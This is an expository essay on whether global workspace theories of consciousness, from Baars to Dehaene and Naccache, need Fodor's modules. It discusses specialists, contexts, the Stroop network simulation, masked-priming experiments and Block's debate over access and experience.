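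Baars's specialists are nested. The language specialist contains one for syntax, which in many models contains one for noun phrases, and this may contain another for the complicated behaviour of the word "the". Specialists can also regroup. A person who jumps on a bicycle needs balance, vision and control of the hands and feet all at once, and Baars thinks a single riding specialist provides them. When the person gets off, the same components become available for walking. If part of the left pedal breaks off, the riding specialist has to separate into its components to some extent, so that the rider can change the one that no longer works.

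Baars concludes that we should not expect to define a processor independently of task and context. This departs further from Fodor than any of the weaker properties above, because Fodor's typical module has no simpler processes as parts and its boundaries are fairly rigid. A moving boundary also raises the same problem as the McGurk effect, because visual information is inside the riding specialist while the person is riding and may be outside it a moment later. One could still ask whether the smallest components are encapsulated, but Baars does not say what they are.

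### Contexts

The theory's three main constructs are the specialists, the workspace and the *context*. A context is a lasting unconscious system that shapes what people experience. Baars describes it as a coalition of specialists that has already settled on one way of processing information and has ready access to the workspace.

One of his examples is the assumption that light comes from above. People tend to see craters as bumps in a photograph of the moon in which the sunlight comes from the bottom. Another is a room that Adelbert Ames designed, with walls shaped so that it looks rectangular although it is lower at one end. A person who walks from one end to the other seems to grow or shrink. A viewer who throws a ping-pong ball against the far wall then sees a crooked room and a person of constant height.

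Fodor could accommodate both examples by placing the assumptions about light and walls in the visual system's own store of information. In the Ames room, knowing that adults do not suddenly grow does not correct the illusion, much as measuring the lines does not correct the Müller-Lyer illusion. The ball provides new sensory evidence, which the visual system may take as input. But Baars also counts goals, attitudes and a person's presuppositions about the world as contexts, and Fodor keeps these kinds of information out of perception.

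Whether the two theories conflict here depends on where a context acts. If it influences only the competition between finished results, the specialists could be encapsulated even though a person's goals affect what that person sees. The "rose" experiments fit this picture if both meanings become active regardless of the sentence and the context then selects one. Alternatively, a context might change the processing inside a specialist, and so change its result.

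Baars is unclear about whether contexts affect processing inside the specialists or the competition for the workspace. He describes contexts as competing or cooperating with messages in the workspace, which suggests that they affect the competition. But he also says that contextual information helps people detect features at every level of every sensory system, such as when letters are easier to recognise in a word than in a nonsense string. This example doesn't settle the question, because a reading specialist could have the vocabulary in its own store. His theory needs contexts to affect conscious experience, and they could do so through either mechanism.

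### What Baars needs, assumes and leaves open

Baars tests his first model by checking whether it accounts for each difference between conscious and unconscious processes. He uses the blackboard to explain the features of conscious processes. Conscious thought is slow because a message needs at least the tacit consent of many specialists. Its contents are consistent because a message that meets strong opposition cannot stay on the blackboard. They come one after another because incompatible messages have to take turns, and they can be about almost anything because many different specialists can contribute.

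Baars does not derive the properties of unconscious processing. He says that the model already assumes that specialists are efficient and relatively isolated, and that their diversity is inherent in it. Autonomy is therefore a premise, which rests on evidence such as the experiments with "rose", and the model's success with conscious thought adds little support to it. Even if specialists often consulted a few of their neighbours directly, conscious thought would still be slow, serial and wide-ranging, for the reasons Baars gives. He does need specialists with different knowledge, and he needs direct communication between them to fall well short of sharing everything with everyone, since otherwise a blackboard would add little. Encapsulation would guarantee both conditions, but Hearsay met them without it.

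Baars also needs specialists that can use a broadcast. A listener notices at once if a friend gets a word, a grammatical ending or an intonation wrong, and Baars explains this by proposing that the conscious sentence reaches all the specialists that know the relevant rules. He leaves open what code the broadcast uses. One suggestion is that many receivers register only the time and place of an event, so a motor specialist would learn little more from a rich visual scene than which way to turn the eyes. Such a specialist would receive every broadcast but miss most of its content, because it could read only information about time and place.

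The open question that matters most for encapsulation is what Baars calls the Threshold Paradox. A message needs the support of other specialists to get into the workspace, but it can recruit them only by being broadcast. Baars offers two solutions. Smaller workspaces might act as a series of waiting rooms, where a message gathers support from larger and larger groups, or every candidate message might get a broadcast too brief for the person to report. In the first case, specialists share results within groups before anything is conscious, so not all specialists can be isolated until the broadcast. In the second, each could work alone until the first brief broadcast reached it. Baars thought the evidence available in 1988 was not enough to choose between the two solutions, and that both might be true.

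## Dehaene's five kinds of processor (1998-2001)

Baars said little about how his specialists work internally and did not tie each one to a place in the brain. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, sorted the specialists into five kinds, named brain areas for each kind, and simulated a small network that contained some of them. They wanted to explain why subtracting 9 from 37 takes mental effort while seeing and moving, which require far more complex processing, do not. They proposed that effortless tasks run on specialised circuits already in place, and that effortful tasks need a workspace to combine these circuits in new ways.

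### Two computational spaces

The model divides the brain into two computational spaces. One is a network of specialised processors that work in parallel. They range from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to areas that combine sight with touch. Each processor has its own patch of cortex, with mostly short- and medium-range connections.

The other space is the global workspace, whose long-range connections come mostly from the second and third of the cortex's six layers. Dehaene and colleagues therefore propose that an area's contribution to the workspace depends on the share of its large output neurons that lie in those layers. This share is especially high in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and in the inferior parietal cortex. Only one representation can occupy the workspace at a time, whereas several can coexist in the processors.

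Dehaene and colleagues write that a processor's local connections "encapsulate" the information relevant to its function, and a caption describes two linked processors as informationally encapsulated. Despite the similar wording, this may not meet Fodor's criterion, which concerns only the information a processor can access. A processor that keeps its own information in could still access its neighbours' information. Dehaene and colleagues cite Fodor's book once, for the human capacity to go beyond modularity by recombining specialised processes.

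The table below lists the five kinds. The first three columns follow Dehaene and colleagues. The last column, which gives the range of subjects each kind covers, is an addition.

| Kind | What it gives the workspace | Main areas | Range of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The present state of the world, including what people are saying | Temporal and inferior parietal cortex | Narrow for each circuit, such as faces or motion |
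| Motor | Control of action, from abstract plans down to gestures and speech | Premotor cortex, basal ganglia, cerebellum, Broca's area | Narrow for gestures, wide for abstract plans |
| Long-term memory | Past percepts and events | Hippocampus and its surroundings, with stores across the cortex | Anything the person has experienced |
| Evaluation | A positive or negative value for the current content | Orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate, amygdala, ventral striatum | Anything in the workspace |
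| Attention | Stronger or weaker signals from chosen processors | Parietal areas, for attention to places | Anything a connected processor handles |

A later diagram by Dehaene and his co-workers labels the same five kinds present, future, past, value and focusing.

### The Stroop simulation

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, such as GREEN printed in red, and the more practised skill of reading interferes. The simulated network had four input units for colour words, four input units for ink colours, and four units for the spoken colour names. Each input unit connected directly to the unit for the matching name, and the connections from words were stronger than those from ink colours. Workspace units had random connections to and from these processors. The connections were patchy, so a region of the workspace that received signals from a group of processors was likely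 to send signals back to the same group.

The workspace affected the processors by multiplication:

activity = sigmoid(A × F(D))

For a colour or word unit, A is the sum of its ordinary inputs and D is the sum of the signals descending from the workspace. The sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. F(D) equals 1 when no descending signal arrives, approaches 2 when D is large and positive, and approaches 0 when D is large and negative. The workspace could therefore almost double the weight of the ink colour and almost cancel that of the word. Whether a unit that receives such signals is still encapsulated is a separate question from whether it handles only one subject.

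The network received a reward signal of +1 after a correct response and −1 after an error. A correct response strengthened the connections between units that had been active together, and an error weakened them. The reward signal also adjusted vigilance, which governed how easily workspace units became active. Vigilance fell by a tenth of its value after a correct response and rose by half the remaining distance to its maximum after an error. Ten correct responses in a row would take it from 1 to about 0.35, and an error would then raise it to about 0.67.

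The network's processors alone could name a patch of colour, or read a word while ignoring its ink. In a run of 200 trials, Dehaene and colleagues switched the network to the Stroop task without warning after trial 20. It kept reading the words, which produced a series of errors. The errors raised vigilance and loosened the connections that held the current workspace pattern together, so the network moved from one pattern to another. This search lasted about 30 trials. In repeated simulations with different starting connections, the network always reached a pattern that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word, after roughly 5 to 50 trials.

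For a while the workspace had to stay active, even on trials where the word and the ink colour agreed, and any lapse in its activity led to an error. With practice, the connections from ink colours to names grew stronger and those from words to names grew weaker, until the processors could do the task without the workspace.

Earlier models of the Stroop task contained units wired in advance to represent the rule. This network improved on them by finding the rule through trial and error, though its random connections had to include a suitable pattern from the start for reward to select it. Dehaene and colleagues also point out that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate behave like the simulated workspace. Both are active in effortful tasks, become less active with practice, and become active again when something new comes up. The model accounts for these findings but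 did not predict them, because they had already been published. They would also fit a theory with a supervisory system and no broadcast, such as the one Tim Shallice had proposed.

The simulation gives even less support to the list of five. Its processors correspond to only two of the kinds, perceptual and motor. An external reward signal stands in for evaluation. The network has no memory processor. When it has to delay its response, it retains the colour because workspace units and processor units keep exciting each other. It has no attention processor either, and descending signals from the workspace do the selecting. The network's success is therefore no evidence that memory and attention are specialists comparable to colour vision.

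### What "module" means in the 2001 article

Dehaene and Naccache give two definitions of a module. Cognitive psychologists, they write, have characterised modules by encapsulation, domain specificity and automatic processing. In neuroscience, modules are specialised circuits that process only specific types of input, from columns of cells tuned to lines at one angle up to areas selective for faces. Dehaene and Naccache decline to discuss whether every psychological module has its own circuit.

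Both definitions report how other people use the word, but Dehaene and Naccache themselves think that brain circuits partially reflect two of the marks. Their evidence for automaticity is that cells selective for faces respond even in anaesthetised animals. For "a form of information encapsulation", they cite studies of anatomy in which connections channel information to particular areas. The argument from anatomy is weaker, because a map of connections shows what information could reach an area but not what the area uses. The channels are also broad, at least in monkeys. Dehaene's 2026 slides cite a review of tracer studies in macaques that found connections between 66% of the pairs of areas, though the long-distance connections are sparse.

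Dehaene and Naccache offer no comparable argument for domain specificity, and they reject two of Fodor's other criteria. High-level processes can run unconsciously, so a specialist's output need not be shallow. Its pathways may come from evolution, development or learning, so it need not mature on an innate timetable. Dehaene and Naccache cite Fodor's concept and adopt part of it loosely.

Their own claim is that a chain of operations can run unconsciously only if a set of "adequately interconnected modular systems" is available to perform every step. For instance, a fearful face that a person does not consciously see can still cause an emotional response, because circuits in the superior colliculus, the pulvinar and the right amygdala are ready to assign an emotional value to faces. Several chains can run at once if they do not make contradictory demands on the same system. A conscious instruction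 can also set up a new chain, which then runs on stimuli that the person never notices. On this view, subtraction takes conscious effort because most people have no ready chain for it.

This condition requires a system for each operation and a route for each result to reach the next system. Encapsulated systems could meet it, since the output of one would become the input of the next, but so could unencapsulated ones. A system could handle one subject or many, as long as it can perform its step. The claim would explain just as much if "specialists" replaced "modular systems".

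The claim may explain too much, because a researcher who discovers a new unconscious ability can always infer that the required systems must already have existed. Testing it would require independent evidence, for example from brain damage, about which systems a person has.

### Vertical and horizontal faculties

Domain specificity is the mark that fits the five kinds least well. The reason goes back to a distinction Fodor draws in the opening chapters of his book between two ways of dividing a mind into mechanisms, or faculties. A *horizontal* faculty performs one kind of operation on any subject. Judgement, in the traditional sense, recognises sameness and difference in paintings, legal cases and moral questions alike. Plato's picture of memory as an aviary is horizontal because all the birds, which stand for pieces of knowledge, are in one enclosure whatever their subject. Fodor adds that,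 by definition, no horizontal faculty could be specific to remembering faces as opposed to tunes. If the same mechanism helped a person identify wildflowers and balance a chequebook, that would be good initial evidence that it was horizontal.

A *vertical* faculty handles one subject and has its own ways of perceiving, remembering and judging within it. Fodor takes this idea from Franz Joseph Gall (1758-1828), the founder of phrenology. Gall believed that there was a faculty for music and another for mathematics, and that memory and attention were only ways in which each faculty worked. Fodor compares memory and attention to acuity, since sight and hearing can each be sharp without there being a separate faculty of sharpness.

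The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that Fodor based his concept of a module on Gall's faculties. He therefore meant modules to contrast with horizontal faculties. By that standard, at least three of Dehaene's five kinds of processor are not modules. The hippocampus and its surroundings help to store and retrieve memories on any subject. Evaluation circuits can attach a value to whatever is in the workspace. Attention can strengthen the signals of a voice, a colour or a place. The upper levels of the motor system, which hold abstract plans, are also horizontal, since people can make plans about anything.

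Evaluation comes out as horizontal if we measure domain specificity as Fodor does, by the range of questions a system answers. It seems to answer only one question, whether something is good or bad, but judgement also answers only one, whether two things are the same. Fodor's account makes judgement horizontal because it answers that question about every subject, so a change of subject has to count as a change of question, for evaluation as well as for judgement.

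Even the distinction between perceptual and motor processors may be horizontal. *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor, suggests that a single language module might serve both listening and speaking. If so, whether a module counts as perceptual or motor depends on what it is connected to, and the mind is more vertical than Fodor thought. Dehaene's first two kinds would then cut across the real modules.

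Dehaene and Naccache don't discuss any of this, but in a footnote they describe one horizontal system as modular. Some researchers had given the hippocampus a central role in consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache reply that it also takes part in learning without awareness and responds to novel faces that people do not consciously see. They conclude that it probably belongs to a modular system that the workspace mobilises only at some times. "Modular" here can only mean that the system has its own job and can work unconsciously.

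### Specialised by operation

The simplest defence of the list is that a specialist needs to specialise in an operation, not a subject. Horizontal faculties are specialists in this sense because each produces its own kind of effect, as judgement produces judgements. Brain anatomy gives this some support. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, points out that structures like the hippocampus and the cerebellum differ in their cells and wiring, so they probably compute different things. She concludes that each seems dedicated to one kind of processing, and that the horizontal division fits them best.

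This defence means dropping domain specificity as a general requirement. It also means dropping the neuroscientists' definition in the 2001 article, because a circuit that stores memories of every kind does not process only specific types of input. Neither change weakens any explanation, because the claim about unconscious chains is already about operations.

The larger problem is that a specialist that accepts any subject has to receive information from many other specialists, so information from separate sources could come together there without a broadcast, while the person is unaware of it. Baars held that specialists need consciousness to connect two unrelated events, and Dehaene and Naccache hold that new combinations of operations need it. If the hippocampus can learn without awareness, they have to explain what it cannot combine unconsciously. They could say that it links only contents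 that existing pathways deliver together, or that it can store a new link unconsciously but cannot use it to run a new sequence of steps. Both answers are plausible, but they depend on what the hippocampus is connected to, which calling it a memory specialist does not specify.

An old complaint against faculty psychology, which the encyclopedia traces through Galen and Leibniz, is that a "faculty of memory" may be only another name for the ability to remember. Computational models can avoid this complaint by specifying what a system computes and how. The 1998 simulation does so for naming colours, but it has no processor for memory or attention.

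### Bundles of narrower systems

Gall would break up the broad categories, so that "memory" becomes a label for many systems that each remember one sort of thing. Dehaene and colleagues do this in part, since they suppose that long-term memories are spread through the cortex according to their original content and the sense they came through. Dehaene and Naccache add that sights and sounds persist briefly in separate buffers. Patricia Goldman-Rakic, whose anatomical work on monkeys they rely on, described the prefrontal cortex as a set of parallel circuits that each specialise in one attribute of a stimulus.

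Bryson's own programs show that such a design can work. She stores memory inside the modules that use it and keeps only one general module, which puts behaviours in order. Even with memory moved into the modules, then, her design still has a part that deals with every subject.

It is hard to establish that human memory is a bundle of separate memories. Gall argued that if people had one memory for everything, someone who remembered music well would remember mathematics equally well. Bryson similarly treats uneven ability as evidence for vertical division. Fodor replies that a single memory may work better on some kinds of material than on others. Strong chess players remember positions unusually well, but the advantage disappears when the arrangement of pieces makes no sense. They remember what they understand, which a separate memory for chess would not explain.

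If memory, evaluation and attention were bundles, every specialist could be domain-specific, but other parts of the theory would have to do more. People can remember the rules of a game that a child invented this morning, though they have had no time to develop a dedicated memory for it. They also compare the values of very different things. The woman at the party who hears her name has to weigh the man's conversation against her friend's story, and separate evaluators for gossip and friendship could not make that comparison without a common scale. The simulation avoids this problem because a single reward signal follows every response. Dehaene and Naccache also have their own reason to resist the division. They suppose that prefrontal circuits converge more in humans than Goldman-Rakic proposed, because otherwise the workspace would itself be modular.

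### Parts of the workspace

One could also remove attention from the list of specialists and treat it as something the workspace does. The simulation already works this way, as does the 2001 account of visual neglect, a condition that often follows damage to the right parietal lobe, in which patients fail to notice things on their left. Dehaene and Naccache treat attention as the opposite of modular processing when they compare neglect with a blind patch caused by retinal damage. They suggest that in neglect, modular visual processing is intact but the amplification that would make its results conscious is missing, whereas with retinal damage the amplification is intact but the visual information is missing. This would explain why people with retinal damage know about their blind patch, while people with neglect usually don't realise that anything is missing.

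The drawback is that attention also works outside consciousness. A sudden new feature in a scene can capture attention before the person is aware of it. In his 2026 slides, Dehaene states that attention can operate on unconscious processors, and he describes a pyramid of selection stages, the last of which controls entry to the workspace. Only that last stage can plausibly belong to the workspace. The lower stages are still specialists, which can select sounds, colours or places.

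Moving memory or evaluation into the workspace would be worse. The hippocampus and the amygdala respond to stimuli that people do not consciously see, so the theory would have to either count those responses as conscious or allow large parts of the workspace to work unconsciously. A workspace that remembered, evaluated and directed attention would also resemble a central executive. Dehaene and Naccache want to avoid such a supervisor, and argue that patterns of workspace activity arise spontaneously and the current context selects among them.

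### Does any specialist need a single subject?

Many perceptual specialists seem to process only one kind of information. For instance, stimulating the motion area MT in monkeys shifts the direction of movement that the monkeys report. However, Dehaene and Naccache note that the face area in the fusiform gyrus may not be entirely specific to faces, because it also seems to be involved when experts look at cars or birds.

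If this area turned out to distinguish between similar members of any familiar category, the explanation of conscious face perception would not change. A face would still become conscious when the workspace amplified the activity that represents it, and an unattended face would still produce only local activity. The finding would remove one of the best examples from Fodor's list and change only a detail about one specialist in global workspace theory.

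The Stroop simulation also requires the ink colour and the word to travel along routes that the workspace can strengthen separately, so that it can favour the ink. If the same units carried both, amplifying them would strengthen the word as much as the ink. But the two routes can carry information about the same subject. A person who looks at a friend's new haircut and remembers the old one has two sources of information about the friend's hair, one perceptual and one from memory, and the workspace could favour either by strengthening its route.

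## Tests of whether unconscious processing is automatic, fast and shallow (since 1998)

Dehaene and Naccache claim that a ready chain of specialists can run unconsciously, and they base this largely on experiments with stimuli that people cannot report. These experiments also bear on four of Fodor's criteria: mandatory operation, speed, shallow outputs and limited central access.

### Masked priming

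Most of the experiments use masked priming, in which a stimulus that people do not see changes how fast they respond to one that they do see. *The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) describes a typical trial. The screen shows a random string of symbols (a *mask*), then a word (the *prime*) for 10 to 50 milliseconds, then another mask, then a second word (the *target*) for about half a second. The target appears 60 to 120 milliseconds after the prime. People report seeing the masks and the target but not the prime.

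Experimenters check these reports by asking people to choose which of two words was the prime. When primes last 29 milliseconds, people typically do no better than chance.

During the main task, experimenters don't ask about the prime. They vary its relation to the target and measure how the response changes. People respond faster to RADIO after the prime "radio" than after a different word, so some specialist must have registered the prime in a form that does not depend on letter case. If a prime helps only because its meaning is close to the target's, some specialist must have processed its meaning.

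### Comparing unseen numbers

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (1998) asked people to press a button with one hand if a target number was larger than 5 and with the other if it was smaller, and swapped the hands halfway through. The primes and targets were 1, 4, 6 and 9, written as digits or words. People responded 24 milliseconds faster when the prime and target were on the same side of 5.

Recordings from the motor cortex showed how the prime had this effect. The experimenters compared activity in the two hemispheres, each of which controls the opposite hand, and found a small early bias towards the hand assigned to the prime, followed by a much larger response to the target that overrode it. If 9 was the prime and 1 the target, the brain briefly began to prepare the wrong hand. Participants had no link between large numbers and one hand before the experiment, so the unseen prime must have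 followed a route that the instructions had just set up.

Koechlin and colleagues (1999) tested whether the prime's number affects responses apart from the hand it calls for. Primes of 6, 7, 8 and 9 all call for the same hand as a target of 9, so differences among them cannot come from preparing a hand. People responded fastest to 9 after 9, and the benefit shrank steadily the further the prime was in value from the target. According to Dehaene, repeating a number helps just as much when the prime is the word NINE and the target is the digit 9, so the benefit does not depend on the symbol's shape. In later experiments with 36 people, repeating the number sped up responses by 7.6 milliseconds, and a prime that called for the same hand as the target sped them up by 11.1.

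### Meaning or a learned link

The effect on the hands could also have another explanation: the experimenters showed the same four numbers repeatedly, so people could have learned to link the sight of each one directly to a hand, without processing its meaning. Abrams and Greenwald (2000) showed that this can happen with words. Their subjects sorted words, including SMUT and BILE, into pleasant and unpleasant. When SMILE was then used as a prime, it sped up the *unpleasant* response, apparently because fragments it shares with SMUT and BILE had become linked to that response.

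In reply, Naccache and Dehaene repeated the number experiment with some numbers that appeared only as primes. People never consciously saw these numbers or responded to them, so they could not have linked them to a hand, but the numbers still primed the correct hand. The effect was present in the first block of trials and did not grow with practice, whereas it should have grown if people were gradually learning a shortcut. Two other groups found priming from new numbers, but Dehaene reports one failure to replicate, in Sid Kouider's unpublished doctoral thesis.

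People probably process the meaning of unseen numbers, but this may not extend to most words. Dehaene suggests that numbers are a favourable case, because digits are among the most common visual symbols and have only one meaning.

### How deep unconscious processing goes

Dehaene's *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* reviews experiments that go further than number comparison. Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) showed people whether they could earn a penny or a pound before each trial of a task that required physical force. An unseen picture of one of these amounts, shown just before the visible one, changed how much force they applied. Lau and Passingham (2007) had people judge either the sound or the meaning of a word, depending on a visible cue. An unseen cue for the other task shifted activity in the brain networks for both tasks and increased errors, although it could not reverse the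 visible cue's effect.

These results refute the claim that unconscious processing is shallow, if "shallow" means that it stops at the look or sound of a stimulus. They are less informative about Fodor's criterion, which concerns the output of a single system. The number task could involve a chain of specialists: one recognises the digit, another retrieves the quantity, a third compares it with 5 and a fourth prepares a hand to respond. Each output would be fairly simple and take little computation, and the processing would be deep because the chain is long. Masked priming shows how far unconscious processing goes, but it can't show how many specialists are involved.

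Fodor could also say that comparing numbers and choosing tasks belong to central thinking, which he never described as always conscious. A workspace theorist cannot give this reply, because they attribute everything that happens without the workspace to specialists. Global workspace theory therefore probably includes some specialists that Fodor would not have counted as modules.

The main limits on unconscious processing probably concern how its results are used, not how deep the processing goes. In Lau and Passingham's experiment and others like it, people had practised with visible cues for hundreds of trials before unseen cues began to affect them. Unseen primes also almost never produce a complete action by themselves. Dehaene compares this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can point accurately to objects they say they cannot see, but only when an experimenter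 makes them respond. Even a very simple result could face both limits.

### Replication and measures of awareness

Psychologists had long doubted that unseen words have any effect. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, noted that the reported effects were statistically weak, published replications were rare and many researchers had unpublished failures. They obtained reliable effects with a "response window", a short, fixed period in which people had to answer. The effects occurred only when the target appeared within about 100 milliseconds of the prime, and an unseen prime did not affect the next trial.

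Researchers also dispute how to establish that people were unaware of a prime. One approach uses d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a person can tell two stimuli apart, whatever the person claims to have seen. It is zero when the person cannot tell them apart at all. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) tested 36 people in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*. No one reported seeing a prime, and the d′ values were −0.04, −0.07 and −0.09, none reliably different from zero.

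Under this standard, a result that does not differ reliably from zero may mean only that the experimenters ran too few trials. A value above zero need not mean that people were aware of the prime either, since unconscious processing can also improve their guesses. Dehaene therefore gives priority to what people say they saw. He supports this with an experiment by Del Cul and colleagues (2007), who flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and varied the delay before the mask. People compared the digit with 5 and rated how visible it was. Accuracy and rated visibility both rose sharply at a delay of around 50 milliseconds, and their thresholds were highly correlated across people.

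Michael Snodgrass and Scott Lepisto criticise the reliance on reports in a commentary printed with Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. A person who says "I saw nothing" has first decided how much evidence counts as seeing something, and may have judged a faint experience too weak to mention. The commentary cites experiments in which people must avoid answering with a word they have just been shown. People often fail to avoid words they claim not to have seen, which suggests that they were unaware of them. But when Visser and Merikle (1999) paid people for avoiding the words, the failures disappeared, so the information must have been available to them.

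This objection is strong against experiments that rely only on reports, but weaker against the number experiments, where people also failed a direct test on the primes. Still, experiments with 12 people each are too small to rule out slight awareness. Evidence from brain damage avoids the problem of very brief stimuli. Dehaene and Naccache note that some people with blindsight point to unseen objects as accurately as people with normal vision. However, these cases also depend on patients' reports that they see nothing.

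### Attention, instructions and mandatory operation

Naccache and colleagues suspected that people process primes only because they are concentrating on the moment when the target will appear. This would conflict with an older view that unconscious processing is automatic and requires no attention. The number experiments fit part of that view, because people cannot decide to process a prime they do not know about.

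They tested this in three experiments that compared identical trials under different expectations. In the first, the target came either at the same moment on every trial or at varying moments. People responded 19 milliseconds faster after primes on the same side of 5 as the target when they could predict the target's timing, but showed no reliable gain when they could not. In the second, people watched a continuous stream of masks, and a green square sometimes warned them that a target was coming. The gain was 13.5 milliseconds with the warning and 0.7 without it. In the third, the word "early" or "late" told people when to expect the target, correctly on 80% of trials. For early targets, the gain was 14.4 milliseconds after a correct cue and 2.5 after a wrong one.

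People also responded more slowly when they did not expect the target, so the prime's effect might have faded by the time they answered. To rule this out, Naccache and colleagues compared the slower half of the attended responses with the faster half of the unattended ones. The prime still sped up responses by 16.4 milliseconds with attention and only 3.8 without it, even though the unattended responses were now faster.

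Dehaene reports that Kunde and colleagues (2003) also changed the priming effect through instructions, by telling people either that the targets would be all the numbers from 1 to 9 or that they would be only 1, 4, 6 and 9. The same study found that after a visible prime conflicted with the target, people were less affected by conflict on the next trial, even if they did not see that trial's prime. An unseen conflict did not have this effect. The Paris Brain Institute's *unconscious under conscious influence* describes a study led by Naccache that found a similar conscious influence on the unconscious processing of ambiguous words.

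Fodor's defenders could reply that attention controls only what enters a module. Closing your eyes doesn't change how vision works, and attending to the wrong moment might likewise just keep the prime out. Naccache and colleagues found that even the benefit of a repeated number disappeared without attention, and they suggest that attention acts early. Dehaene also considers the possibility that the specialists process the prime fully, but the system that decides between the two hands collects evidence only when the person expects a target. Processing would then be mandatory, and only the use of its results would depend on attention.

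Response times cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because any effect on them has to pass through the decision. Kiefer and Brendel (2006), a study Dehaene also reviews, is more informative because it recorded the N400, a brain response that reflects how a word's meaning relates to what came before. Unseen words evoked a much larger N400 when people attended to the right moment, so attention seems to affect the processing of meaning and not just the decision.

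But attention is not always necessary. In the attentional blink, a word that people miss while their attention is still occupied with an earlier stimulus can evoke a largely or even completely intact N400. These words are less heavily masked than the number primes. Perhaps weak signals need attention to be processed far, while strong ones trigger the specialists without it. This would also fit the Stroop task, where the interfering word is clearly visible. The best-supported conclusion is that many specialists start without any decision by the person, but that the person's current task influences which stimuli the specialists process and how far.

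### Speed

Masked priming gives good evidence that some unconscious processing is fast. Vorberg and colleagues (2003) asked people whether a target arrow pointed left or right, and 14 to 84 milliseconds before it they flashed another arrow that people did not consciously see. Responses were slower when the two arrows pointed in different directions than when they matched, by about the length of the delay between them. We would expect this if the brain begins to prepare a response as soon as it has processed the first arrow, and continues until the target takes over. Seen and unseen words and digits evoke much the same brain activity for the first 270 milliseconds, and the activity from unseen ones has nearly gone by 500 milliseconds.

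These figures fit Fodor's rough limit of half a second, but the method can detect only fast processes. If a specialist needed two seconds to analyse a masked word, the word's signal would be gone before it finished, and no priming experiment would reveal the specialist. How long a prime's effect lasts also differs from how fast the prime is processed, since a fast process could leave a lasting result.

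Baars's pairs of conscious and unconscious processes include a possible example of slow unconscious processing. When people set a problem aside and the answer later occurs to them, some unconscious process may have been working on it for hours. Masked priming cannot show whether this happens, because it concerns only what happens to a stimulus within the first second.

### Limited central access and Block's question

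Global workspace theory requires some processing steps that people cannot report. The workspace holds one content at a time, but understanding a single sentence takes many specialists and many steps. If every step had to pass through the workspace, the specialists could not work in parallel, and the theory would have no unconscious processing to contrast with conscious processing.

Masked priming is weak evidence that people cannot report the steps specialists take, because the experimenters choose stimuli that people cannot report. Masking also hides the whole stimulus, whereas Fodor's criterion concerns the steps behind a result that the person can report. Sentence comprehension is better evidence. Some of Dehaene's own results do suggest hidden steps, however. Brain imaging revealed separate codes for letters in a fixed position, letters in any position and larger units up to whole words,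 but response times seemed to depend only on the whole-word code.

Block asks whether a module's inner states, such as the visual system's representation of sharp changes in brightness, could be conscious even though nobody can report them. This is hard to test. The obvious method is to find out what happens in the brain when people are certain that they are conscious of something, and then look for the same thing inside modules. But whenever people are certain of this, the brain is also doing whatever makes the experience reportable. If we count that activity as part of consciousness, we have ruled out unreportable experience from the start, and if we leave it out, we have already allowed it.

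One of his examples is a patient, G.K., whose brain injury prevents him from reporting an object on his left when there is another on his right. When G.K. says that he sees no face on the left, the face area in his brain still responds almost as strongly as when he does see one. He may have an experience that he does not know about, or the activity in the face area may not be enough for an experience, and he would report no face in either case.

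Block had already taken seriously the possibility of experience without report in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001). He describes noticing the noise of a jackhammer during an intense conversation and realising that it has been going on for some time. He concedes that the impression of having heard it all along may be a false memory.

Block's main evidence in the later paper comes from experiments by George Sperling (1960), who briefly showed people an array of letters. People say they saw all the letters, but they can name only a few. If a cue given after the array disappears tells them which part to report, they can name the letters in that part accurately, whichever part it is. Block infers that they experienced more letters than they could access. If he is right, experience does not depend on access, and people might experience some of a module's inner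 states.

Workspace theorists reject this inference, but they disagree about how to explain the result. In their commentary on Block, Naccache and Dehaene propose that only rough content enters the workspace at first, such as that there are many letters. People could then say that they saw all the letters without having been conscious of each one's identity. Murray Shanahan and Baars propose that the workspace briefly broadcasts information about the whole array, most of which is lost from short-term memory before people can report it.

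These explanations lead to different predictions. Naccache and Dehaene expect that a viewer might not notice if someone secretly replaced a letter before the viewer attended to it. Shanahan and Baars allow more detail in the first broadcast, so a specialist might detect the change. Both explanations keep experience tied to the workspace, so the experiment does not force us to accept Block's view. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, also argues that the evidence fits a view on which experience and the workspace go together.

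But an explanation that avoids unreportable experience does not show that no such experience exists. Naccache and Dehaene mainly object that nobody can test Block's claim without relying on reports. This is a good reason not to build a theory on unreportable experience, but it also means they cannot show that a module's inner states are not experienced.

Fodor's criterion of limited central access would still hold even if Block is right, because a person might experience a specialist's inner steps without being able to report them or use them in reasoning.

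### Verdicts on the four marks

Global workspace theory requires only part of Fodor's criterion of mandatory operation. Some specialists have to start without a signal from the workspace, since a person cannot choose to process something they have not noticed. The woman at the party would not have heard her name if her speech specialists had started only after she decided to listen. But the theory does not require that specialists always finish once they start, or that her current task has no effect on them. The experiments support this weaker version of the criterion and are evidence against the claim that all unconscious processing is independent of attention.

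There is good evidence that the unconscious processes masked priming can detect are fast, but global workspace theory sets no time limit on specialists. They only have to be fast enough for their jobs. A specialist that guides a hand towards a moving ball has a fraction of a second, while one that works on a problem overnight can send its answer to the workspace in the morning.

Global workspace theory does not need specialists to have shallow outputs, and the evidence is against a general rule that unconscious processing is shallow. It is not known whether each specialist's output is shallow, because nobody knows how many specialists contribute to a result such as "larger than 5". The theory's explanations would be the same if a single specialist produced that result. They depend on the claim that a new sequence of operations needs the workspace, and a sequence can be new even if each step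 is simple.

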